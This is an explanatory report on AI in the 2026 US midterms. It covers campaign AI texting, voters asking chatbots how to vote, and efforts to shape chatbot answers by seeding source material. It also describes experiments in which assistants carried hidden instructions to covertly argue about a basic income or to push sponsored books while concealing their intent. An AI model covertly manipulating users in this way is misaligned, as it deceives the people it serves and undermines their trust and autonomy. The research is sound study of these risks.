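During the 2026 midterms, American campaigns began using AI to hold text conversations with voters. A person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI system takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Convos, a company that sells such a system, advises campaigns to open with an introduction and a question. Its software answers voters' replies within 30 seconds, in any language. Campaigns load these systems with approved material and instructions for engaging people, and the systems record what each voter cares about. Some systems also try to change voters' minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

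The practice was growing, but nobody has a reliable count of the campaigns involved. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than a hundred in 2026. By July it had about half that number. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. Ace Parsi, a Democratic congressional candidate in West Virginia, used it even though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local consent. He told CBS News that the texts were another way to make people feel heard. A candidate with few volunteers has an obvious reason to use such a tool, since it can hold thousands of conversations in a day.

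Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that by July it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts. It said that 5% to 10% of people replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied went on to exchange ten or more texts. That means 0.5% to 2% of recipients had a long exchange, which is consistent with the number of conversations if the company counted only long exchanges. The comparison is approximate because the company may have texted some people more than once. A partner in the firm said that some people talked to its system for hours.

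These figures are estimates of take-up, the share of people offered a persuasive conversation who have one. A news feature on AI persuasion in *Science* in August 2026 reported a similar number, with only 73 of about 8,000 people (0.9%) willing to talk politics with an AI. The feature is a secondary source for that result, and its meaning depends on who made the offer and how. Many people also refuse when a human stranger asks them to discuss politics. Still, both numbers are far below the take-up among the paid volunteers in survey experiments.

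Take-up may also depend on disclosure. North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering a rule for election information. Josh Justice, who runs a company that helps people text voters themselves, told NPR that a disclaimer makes AI texting more acceptable but defeats its purpose. The experiments only partly support this claim. Lin and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their views, and Chen and colleagues found no loss of persuasiveness when a chatbot called itself an AI. If disclosure makes AI texting less effective, it will probably be because fewer people reply.

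The companies report how many people reply and how long they stay, but not how many change their minds. Few of their clients want to discuss the matter publicly. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said this is because candidates want to protect their methods and are unsure how the public will react. Nathan Rifkin, co-chief executive of a rival firm, worried that a system might give false information or that someone might provoke it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. The conversations may be useful to a campaign even if they persuade nobody, because they are a cheap way to find out what thousands of voters want.

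### Voters who ask a chatbot

Campaigns struggle to get voters' attention, but a chatbot already has the attention of a voter who asks it for help. Javaid (2026) reported in *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* that by early October 2026, as early voting began, some people were using AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes several people who asked chatbots how to vote in the spring primaries. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, but it declined. She then asked it for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with voting strategically, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman, to stop a Republican. ChatGPT also declined at first when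 Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked which candidate for governor was the most libertarian. After he told it to go by the candidates' records, it suggested Brad Raffensperger.

People gave convenience as a reason. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, filled in his whole ballot with Claude in less than half an hour and called it the most informed voting he had ever done. Rikki Powers in Baltimore estimated that his research took one hour, including checking some of the links, compared with 20 hours before his previous vote. Johnson felt lazy and was not sure everything was correct. A reporter found these few people, so their accounts can't show how common any of this is.

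In most of these cases the user supplied the values and the chatbot looked for candidates who matched them, much as a printed voter guide might. Rand, who had used AI to choose school board candidates, told the New York Times that such tools tend to mirror users' biases and present candidates from the voter's own point of view. If the tools did nothing else, they would make people vote more consistently with their existing politics, without favouring either party.

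A voter's stated values do little to decide between two candidates from the same side, so more depends on how the chatbot weighs the candidates. Siebelink had narrowed his options to two Democrats before he asked Claude how to vote strategically, and Taylor's values were compatible with either Bass or Raman. Millions of people also use the same few models. If a model tends to give similar voters the same answer, its mistakes won't cancel out as the mistakes of many separate friends and newspapers might.

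The wording of a question can also affect the answer. In the spring of 2026, a reporter from NOTUS, a political news outlet, asked ChatGPT about Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in North Carolina. ChatGPT gave both the criticisms and his supporters' defence when the reporter asked about his record on crime, but called him a poor fit for moderate Republicans when asked whether they should support him. The second answer is close to a voting recommendation, although AI companies say they design their models to be neutral.

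Researchers and reporters also found errors in chatbots' answers. Finn, Bell and colleagues found in *The 2026 Midterms* that chatbots tended to give answers about national politics and could invent answers to questions that needed a nuanced reply. Just before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. OpenAI had tried to fix the errors about voting. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT drew its information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. Official data could not settle which candidate was better, for example in a race for judge.

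Yamil Velez, a political scientist who studies AI persuasion, told the New York Times that people should compare chatbots with what voters would otherwise do, since few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search instead, but the AI tools were becoming more accurate. He still thought the tools favoured candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find.

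### How often people ask

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on political use. It produces them by having Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions about each one. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day, and *Elections and AI in 2024* gives an earlier baseline.

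| Conversations counted | Period | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Election-related, all Anthropic products | 2024 as a whole | Under 0.5% |
| Election-related, all Anthropic products | Weeks before the 2024 vote | Just over 1% |
| Politics, policy or social issues, US Claude.ai | One week in September 2026 | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting, US Claude.ai | The same week | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for, US Claude.ai | The same week | 0.01% |
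| Politics, broadly defined, US Claude.ai | Election Day 2026 | About 10% |
| Elections or voting, US Claude.ai | Election Day 2026 | Over 5% |

The share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high on Election Day as six weeks earlier. If requests for a recommendation rose in proportion, they would have made up about one conversation in a thousand that day. The 2024 figures cover more products, including those that businesses build on Claude, so the table can't show how much political use grew between the two elections.

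The 0.01% figure is rough, since it amounts to at most about 25 of the 250,000 conversations sampled. It may also leave out people who get advice without directly asking for it. Johnson's question about the most libertarian candidate might count as a request for information, although he asked because he had to vote. Claude's users may also differ from ChatGPT's much larger user base, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that people use its product to reach their own conclusions.

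But Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which analyzed other Anthropic data, points in the same direction. It found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, a much lower share than for other subjects. Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, which placed it next to home furnishing in a ranking of 189 topics. That is about a tenth of Anthropic's 5.75%, probably because Anthropic's category includes any conversation that touches on public policy or social issues. The share of political conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

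Estimates for all chatbots together are much less reliable. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that a study by the marketing company Evertune, commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, estimated 650,000 political prompts a week. According to a Pew Research Center survey that McQue cites, about half of American adults use chatbots. That is roughly 130 million people. If each of them had only one conversation a week and 5.75% of those conversations touched on politics, there would be about 7.5 million political conversations a week. Evertune therefore either counted politics much more narrowly than Anthropic or missed many political prompts.

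After the vote, Anthropic reported that people were much more likely to want Claude's help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. This makes sense, since a voter who knows nothing about three candidates for a judgeship has more use for advice than one choosing a senator. But voters are also least able to notice a bad answer in these contests.

### Changing what the chatbots say

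Campaigns can influence voters through other organizations' chatbots by changing the material those chatbots draw on. This differs from a company biasing its own chatbot, because a chatbot influenced this way may still be working as its developer intends.

Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that ChatGPT and Gemini gave only basic information about him and left out his focus on small businesses. He published a page of questions and answers about himself on his campaign website. In a later test, the chatbots connected his personal history to his policies, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Lloyd found the process easier than he had expected.

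Specialists call the practice answer engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that recruits candidates, built a tool for it. Run for Something Action's *CampSight* advertises a service that puts voters' likely questions to the major chatbots every day, compares the answers about a candidate with those about opponents, and recommends what the campaign should publish or rewrite. It runs the questions in ordinary browser sessions because chatbots answer differently when software queries them directly. Jordan Haines, who leads the team, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the answers. Haines has a product to promote, but Lloyd's experience suggests the claim is plausible for a little-known candidate with almost nothing else about them online.

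Better-known politicians have less control over what chatbots say about them, because chatbots have much more material to draw on. Evertune's study found that chatbots cited news coverage most often. The individual pages they cited most were explainers, including some from party platforms and campaign websites. In Georgia's Senate race, the chatbots repeatedly cited Jon Ossoff's detailed, clearly labelled issue pages, which gave him an advantage in citations over his opponent, Mike Collins. Republicans had the advantage on the economy because they had told the same story across many outlets, and the chatbots repeated it more coherently than they did the Democrats' scattered arguments.

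According to Stocktonia, the team building CampSight found that popular chatbots often left paywalled publications and news companies that had sued AI developers out of their answers. Those publications may include the ones that have investigated a candidate most closely. Without their reporting, a campaign's own free and neatly formatted pages are likely to influence the answers more.

*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) summarises tests by the Washington Post of the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but by the second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief too. The results show that one person with little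 money can put material in front of a very large audience, which Burtell and Woodside did not anticipate when they predicted that power would shift to those with the most money and data. Because the figures count citations, they don't measure how far the site changed what the answers recommended.

Six months before the election, most of the strategists NOTUS interviewed had done little about chatbots. Pat Dennis said that nobody had yet written the playbook, though his liberal group, American Bridge, was already publishing its research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots could easily find. The advice at the time was to publish direct, clearly written pages and to spread the same content across many platforms, since Gemini reportedly relies heavily on YouTube and Grok on X. Both parties can follow this advice, so any advantage may last only until opponents catch up.

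### Did any of this change votes?

No published study shows that AI persuasion changed votes in the 2026 midterms. Anthropic's post-election report covers what people asked, and the texting companies have released counts of messages and replies. The studies of chatbots' answers examine only the answers. Lin and colleagues measured stated preferences among people who had agreed to take part in an experiment.

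A small effect would be very hard to detect, so the lack of evidence for one gives little reason to think there was none. Suppose a campaign took a million voters, sent AI texts to half of them and surveyed everyone afterwards. If 1% of those texted had a conversation with the AI, and their ratings each rose by 3 points, the average for the half million would rise by 0.03 points. If ratings had a standard deviation of 40 points, the typical chance error in comparing the two groups would be about 0.08 points, more than twice the effect.

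In a better design, the campaign would send everyone the same first text, then randomly assign only those who replied to either an AI persuader or a short neutral message. This would exclude the many people who ignored the text, who would otherwise dilute the effect. Under the same assumptions, about 2,800 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shift. Vector Political had several times that many conversations in half a year, so its clients could have run such a test even if most people ignored the follow-up survey, but none has published a result. A test of turnout would cost even less, because American states record who voted, though not for whom.

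Advice that voters seek for themselves is harder to study because people who choose to consult a chatbot about a judicial race differ from people who don't. Researchers could encourage a randomly chosen group to consult one, then compare how people in each group say they voted. Obscure contests would be the best place to look because voters ask for advice about them more often and start with weaker opinions, and because a chatbot can get most of its information about them from a single website. An effect of a few hundred votes could decide some of these races without showing up in any national poll.

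## An eight-week trial of covert persuasion in an everyday assistant

Grok's off-topic remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa began after an xAI employee changed its system prompt at 3:15 a.m. California time on 14 May 2025. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which users don't normally see. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reproduces a reply that explains a message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite and then turns to an anti-apartheid song. Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got the same material.

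The replies made nearly identical points whatever the question. Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response in by hand and mistakenly made it appear far too often. xAI said the employee had broken its rules, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. In February it had also blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

People noticed the May change quickly because it was clumsy. The investor Paul Graham worried about what would happen if the owners of popular AI systems adjusted the systems' opinions from one day to the next. xAI's later changes were closer to what he had in mind. New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July 2025, Grok's answers had moved to the right on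 more than half of them, especially on government and the economy. Its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers.

An owner can therefore quickly change a chatbot's political answers with a few lines of text. The reporters' test could not show whether users' opinions changed too. Velez and colleagues designed their field experiment to measure what an owner could achieve by influencing users less openly.

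### A working assistant with a hidden instruction

In June and July 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in those states generally, but similar in age and gender.

The assistant worked much like a commercial one. It could search the web, handle files and hold spoken conversations, and it ran on either DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another chatbot could ask that chatbot to summarise their preferences, which the new assistant used to personalise its replies. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to try the assistant on tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale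 during that time.

The researchers then divided 3,160 active users at random into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue about a universal basic income.
- 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about a basic income during the final survey.

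In the final survey, everyone outside the third group chatted about autumn instead. The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week of the eight-week trial in which they held at least ten conversations.

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no conditions. The researchers chose it as the topic to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on the policy, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. It also comes up naturally in conversations about work, money and automation. AI companies have a plausible motive for promoting it, as a response to unemployment that their products might cause.

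The assistant argued against the participant's existing view. It made the case against a basic income to 903 people, nearly all supporters, and for it to 519, nearly all opponents. The researchers assigned the few neutral participants a direction at random. They instructed the model to watch for conversations that touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, to mention a basic income in passing, and to add one or two sentences of argument "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". If someone asked for help with a budget after losing a job, for example, the assistant might finish the budget and then remark that a guaranteed monthly payment would make gaps in income easier to survive. It could raise the subject only once in a conversation, and only if an opening arose. A second model checked mentions in a reply's closing paragraph and deleted those that seemed forced.

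### One open conversation against eight weeks

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about a basic income on five-point scales, before and after the embedded chat. The researchers used the answers from before the chat to measure covert persuasion and those from after it to measure the effect of the open conversation.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
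|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 SD (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month (95% confidence interval) | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
| People in the comparison | 2,566 | 1,406 |

The evidence that covert persuasion had any effect is fairly thin. The result counts as statistically significant because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. They registered that choice before collecting outcome data, so it is legitimate, but the ordinary confidence interval just includes zero. The evidence that the effect was small is much stronger, since even the top of the interval is only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

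The hypothetical vote leaves more room for worry. A one-point shift from no to yes changes the margin by two points, which could decide a close referendum. The interval includes shifts nearly four times as large, as well as a small shift in the opposite direction. The trial was too small to rule out an effect big enough to change a close result, though it did rule out a landslide caused by covert persuasion.

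The ratio of roughly ten to one also depends on when the researchers measured each effect. They measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by the time of the survey. In the 19-model study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation in this trial faded at the same rate, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 SD after a month, about four times the covert effect. If it faded to about a seventh, as the AI systems' effect did in the contest with the debaters, it would be 0.05 SD.

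An assistant with a permanent hidden instruction could keep renewing its small effect, but an effect from one conversation can only fade. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later to test how long both effects lasted. They cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so they could not measure how quickly the large one faded.

Weekly surveys over the eight weeks showed no sign that covert persuasion was building up, though they included only one question about a basic income. The estimated effect ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD and was never distinguishable from zero.

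### How rarely the subject came up

People in the covert group had 92,308 conversations during the trial, or about 65 each. The assistant mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of them, roughly two per person. Only 60% of the group had at least one such conversation.

The researchers had to change the assistant to reach even that figure. They had expected nearly everyone to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third of the group had. They then added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to its home page, for all three groups. At the earlier rate, it would have taken another 11 weeks to reach the same share of people.

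Most political subjects would have come up even less often. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5%, but immigration came up in only 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. An owner who wanted to change minds about abortion would have had a natural opening in about one conversation in 2,500. Elections came up in only 0.7% of conversations, even though the midterms were less than three months away. Claude's users also rarely discuss elections.

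Mentions were rare partly because the assistant was cautious, however. A classifier identified about 18 conversations per person in which the assistant could have brought up a basic income, and it did so in only 11% of them. When the researchers tested the instruction beforehand on 100 messages from earlier conversations, it produced a mention in 23% to 30% of cases. The paid tasks in the first four weeks included researching economic data, which may have made those conversations unusually suitable. Even so, a less cautious assistant could have raised the subject several times as often, even if people talked no more about economics than they did.

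The assistant also failed to make its case in many of the conversations where it did mention the policy. It worked in arguments for a basic income more easily than arguments against it, and when arguing against, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. Only 44% of the covert group had at least one conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

If people had never received the argument but would have responded strongly to it, rarity alone could explain the small result. Velez and colleagues tested this by estimating the effect on those whom the assistant actually reached. Comparing those people directly with everyone else would be misleading, because people who talk about money a lot may differ in other ways. The researchers instead divided the effect on the whole group by the increase in the share of people who received the argument. Among those who answered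 the final survey, the instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points, so the estimate is

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

The exact figure is 0.068 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.136. The method assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who never received the argument. That seems reasonable, although a hedged mention might still have had some influence.

By this estimate, the rarity of the covert arguments explains only about a factor of two in the tenfold gap. Even counting only the people who received those arguments, the open conversation was about five times as effective.

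### Weak mentions or fading ones

The obvious explanation is that the covert messages were brief. In a typical covert conversation that raised the policy, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. With about two such conversations each, members of the covert group read an average of around 120 words in sentences naming a basic income over eight weeks, fewer than the other group read in one sitting. A passing remark also has to compete for attention with whatever the person wanted to know. It can't include the dozens of claims that seem to have made AI systems persuasive in the contest with the debaters, and it rarely leads to an exchange in which the system could answer objections.

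Forgetting probably contributes to the gap as well. About a quarter of those who took the final survey had held a conversation with an opening for the subject in the preceding 24 hours. In this group the covert effect was 0.099 SD, and the estimate for those who received the argument was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for the full sample. When the researchers counted openings over the preceding week, the estimate for those who received the argument dropped to 0.087 SD. This pattern is consistent with a brief mention having some effect that people mostly forget within days. If so, the tenfold gap combines the rarity of openings, forgetting, and the weakness of a brief mention, each of which multiplies it by between two and three.

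That breakdown is rough because the researchers devised the 24-hour comparison after seeing the data. People who discuss economics the day before a survey may also be easier to persuade on the subject. But if forgetting matters this much, an owner could recover some of the loss by saving the mentions for the last days before a vote.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether attitudes changed more among people who received more arguments. To predict how often the subject would come up for each person, they replayed that person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction in place. People in the top third by this measure later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the two groups' attitudes changed by about the same amount. The researchers take this as evidence that the messages did little to persuade the people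 who received them.

The test probably couldn't have detected a difference, though. If every persuasive conversation had added an equal amount, the effect in the top third would have been only about 0.03 SD larger than in the bottom third. The whole sample was barely large enough to distinguish an effect of that size from zero, and each third was much smaller. The result rules out a steep increase with repetition but not a modest one.

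### When the subject is already on the table

A side experiment in July, before the main trial began, tested whether the platform could covertly change opinions when people did discuss the chosen subject. For conversations about social media and mental health, the researchers randomly instructed the assistant either to present the benefits and not volunteer any harms, or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to talk about social media.

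The one-sided assistant moved attitudes by 0.168 SD in favour of social media (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later the effect was 0.101 SD, about 60% of its original size. It was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks, and by nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the change came from people agreeing less with two statements, that heavy use damages young people's mental health and that scientists consider social media harmful.

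Velez and colleagues present this experiment as a check that their kind of instruction can work, but it is only an imperfect check because the social media instruction was much more forceful. That instruction let the assistant argue throughout a conversation and told the model to phrase its web searches to turn up evidence of benefits. The experiment does show that an assistant can persuade people covertly once the subject is under discussion, and that the effect can last for weeks. The comparison was also demanding, since the other group heard both sides instead of having an unrelated chat.

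*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes a similar result in a different product. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI system suggested how to complete their sentences. When the suggestions favoured one side, the attitudes people later expressed moved towards it, and most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. They were already writing about the issue, so the system didn't have to bring it up.

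Hidden persuasion did little in the eight-week trial because the assistant had to bring up a subject that people hadn't asked about, and do so briefly enough to avoid suspicion, not because such persuasion is weak in itself. A chatbot doesn't have this problem when voters ask it about a ballot measure or shoppers ask it which product to buy.

### What users noticed

People in the covert group agreed slightly more than the ordinary assistant's users that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). Both groups trusted their assistant about equally.

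People noticed the persuasion far more in the open conversation. It raised their sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them by 1.55 SD, compared with 0.13 SD for covert persuasion, and their sense that it was biased by 1.28 SD, compared with 0.12. Both ratios are a little above ten to one, close to the ratio between the two effects on attitudes. The match may be a coincidence, since one set of ratings was of a chat that had just ended and the other was of a platform people had used for weeks. But it suggests that hiding the persuasion gained very little, because it reduced the effect on attitudes by about the same factor as it reduced how much people noticed.

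The covert group was also 0.13 points less willing to recommend the platform to a friend and 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. The instruction had moved their views on a basic income by only 0.05 points. A company using such an instruction would lose some goodwill among its users in return for a very small change in opinion.

The researchers conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost that could deter companies from attempting it. Their evidence is suggestive but weak. They added these questions late in the trial and treat the answers as exploratory, and the results are only just statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions asked. Members of the covert group sent about four fewer messages each over the eight weeks, a difference well within the range of chance. But they were paid for ten conversations a week, which gave them a reason to keep using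 the assistant that ordinary customers don't have.

A simulation supports the idea that users would like the assistant's replies less if it persuaded more forcefully. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that the covert assistant had answered with a mention of a basic income, and generated a new reply to each under the openly persuasive instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher. The gap was 0.76 SD when the openly persuasive reply brought up a basic income, and there was no detectable gap when it did not. The model's predictions suggest that users who ask about something else don't want a political argument in return.

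Suspicion can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed and saw a picture of Sam Altman with one of its politicians. The conversation then shifted their views 28% less than it shifted the views of people who had read nothing. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

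These costs depend on users disliking the bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people about a slant against their own party, and Velez and colleagues' assistant always argued against the user's view. A slant that users share may cost a company nothing, and could even attract customers. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to his rivals' "woke" chatbots. An owner can also accept losing subscriptions if political influence is worth more to them. The commercial argument is most convincing for a company whose customers hold many different views and can easily switch to a competitor.

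### Limits that make the estimate too high

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. Several features of their trial made even the small covert effect larger than an assistant's owner could usually expect.

The researchers deliberately chose an easy topic. A basic income is probably closer to the Massachusetts drug measure, on which chatbots changed people's views fairly easily, than to the choice between Harris and Trump. They expect a smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

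They also produced some of the exposure themselves by paying for conversations and adding the news story and suggested questions. These additions came near the end, so many people first encountered the argument in the last three weeks and had less time to forget it before the survey.

Every participant heard the case against their own position, which leaves the most room for movement. An owner promoting one side would direct much of the persuasion at people who already agreed. Among opponents of a basic income who heard the case for it, the covert effect was 0.057 SD. A third of the covert group started out as opponents, so a campaign for a basic income would have shifted the whole group's average opinion by only about 0.02 SD, plus any effect on people who were neutral or already in favour.

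### Limits that make it too low

The hidden instruction was mild, and an owner could choose a stronger one. The assistant used about one in nine of its opportunities to persuade, writing a sentence or two each time. If it had used three times as many and each mention had worked equally well, the effect would have approached 0.1 SD. Users would presumably have noticed more, but Grok's owner kept adjusting its politics after people noticed in May 2025.

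No one had trained the models to persuade, either. In the 19-model study, such post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. A gain that large would raise the covert effect to 0.05 SD, which is still small. The gain might be smaller in practice, because it averaged only 0.6 percentage points for models that their developers had already post-trained heavily, like those most people use. Training improves what a model writes when it has an opportunity to persuade, but does not by itself create more opportunities.

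Participants also knew they were in a study, and the consent form said they might see persuasive information. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which a general warning before a conversation made people harder to persuade. A line in a consent form weeks earlier is probably a weaker warning than one shown just before a chat, but it could have made some participants more alert than ordinary customers would be.

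Paying the users could have biased the result in either direction. The payments produced more conversations, but someone who needs ten conversations to earn $4 may ask trivial questions and skim the answers, and take serious questions about work or money to the chatbot they used before. People who rely on an assistant by choice might use it less often but read its answers much more carefully.

The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions about one policy. An owner could also change which sources the assistant retrieves, or give it a broad political slant that affects many subjects slightly. The assistant would have far more chances to express a broad slant than it had to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues argue that a broad slant would also be easier to catch, because auditors could put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and see the answers change. The New York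 Times did this with Grok, but its reporters had Grok's old system prompts and could use them to recreate its earlier behaviour. If a company trained the slant into a new model, outsiders would have no prompt to read and might struggle to tell a deliberate bias from an accidental one. Auditors could also miss a slant that the company showed only to certain users.

People may use an assistant for years, but this trial lasted two months, and participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when the covert persuasion began. The effect was larger among those who already trusted it than among those who did not (0.060 SD against 0.021), though the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the effect could grow as people come to trust an assistant more. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five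 days, found that several changes in how people related to the AI came mainly from repeated use, and less from personalisation. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether an assistant has more influence on someone after three years than after three months.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) describes a social media experiment of similar length. In 2023, the experiment randomly assigned active American users of X to see posts either in chronological order or as selected by the platform's algorithm. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm held more conservative opinions. The shifts were 0.08 to 0.12 SD, according to PsyPost, or two to four times the assistant's covert effect. The algorithm may not have been meant to persuade anyone, but it determined what people saw and could show them posts on subjects they hadn't raised.

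Assistants are starting to share that advantage. The trial's daily digest was a small feed inside a chatbot, and together with the suggested questions it nearly doubled the number of people who encountered the hidden argument in three weeks. An assistant that opens each morning with its own selection of news would depend much less on what its users ask.

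## Sponsored recommendations and advertising in chatbots

Shoppers who ask a chatbot what to buy give it a chance to persuade them, which the assistant in the eight-week trial seldom had. Many of these shoppers have no firm preference, and sellers have an obvious reason to pay for influence over the answer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how far a chatbot could steer people towards products that its operator wanted to promote.

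### Choosing an e-book

In January and February 2026, researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 popular titles at an average price of $7.40. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books that each person saw and made them "sponsored". The sponsored books therefore suited the reader no better or worse than the others, and someone unaffected by the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

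Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba. One version of the chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The other three versions had instructions to persuade people to pick the sponsored book.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book (95% confidence interval) | Detection score |
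|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% |

People named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score is the average share of those books that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

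Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. The five models were about equally persuasive, so a company wouldn't need to train a special model to get this result. Persuasion nearly tripled the share compared with search, but that gap may be particular to this task, because putting sponsored books at the top of the search page barely raised their selection above chance. Paid placement presumably works better in real shops, or sellers wouldn't keep buying it.

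Only 22% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot said they noticed any bias. Of the books these people said it favoured, 80% were sponsored. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, the share who noticed bias fell to 15%.

Hiding the intent also made the chatbot much less persuasive. The share of sponsored choices fell from 41 percentage points above the 20% baseline to 21 points above it, and the detection score also fell by about half. As in the eight-week trial, an operator who wanted less suspicion had to accept less influence.

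### What a label tells the shopper

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. With about 400 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have left about half of the participants choosing a sponsored book. The researchers ran the labelled and unlabelled versions in separate experiments a few weeks apart, so the comparison is slightly weaker than one between groups recruited together.

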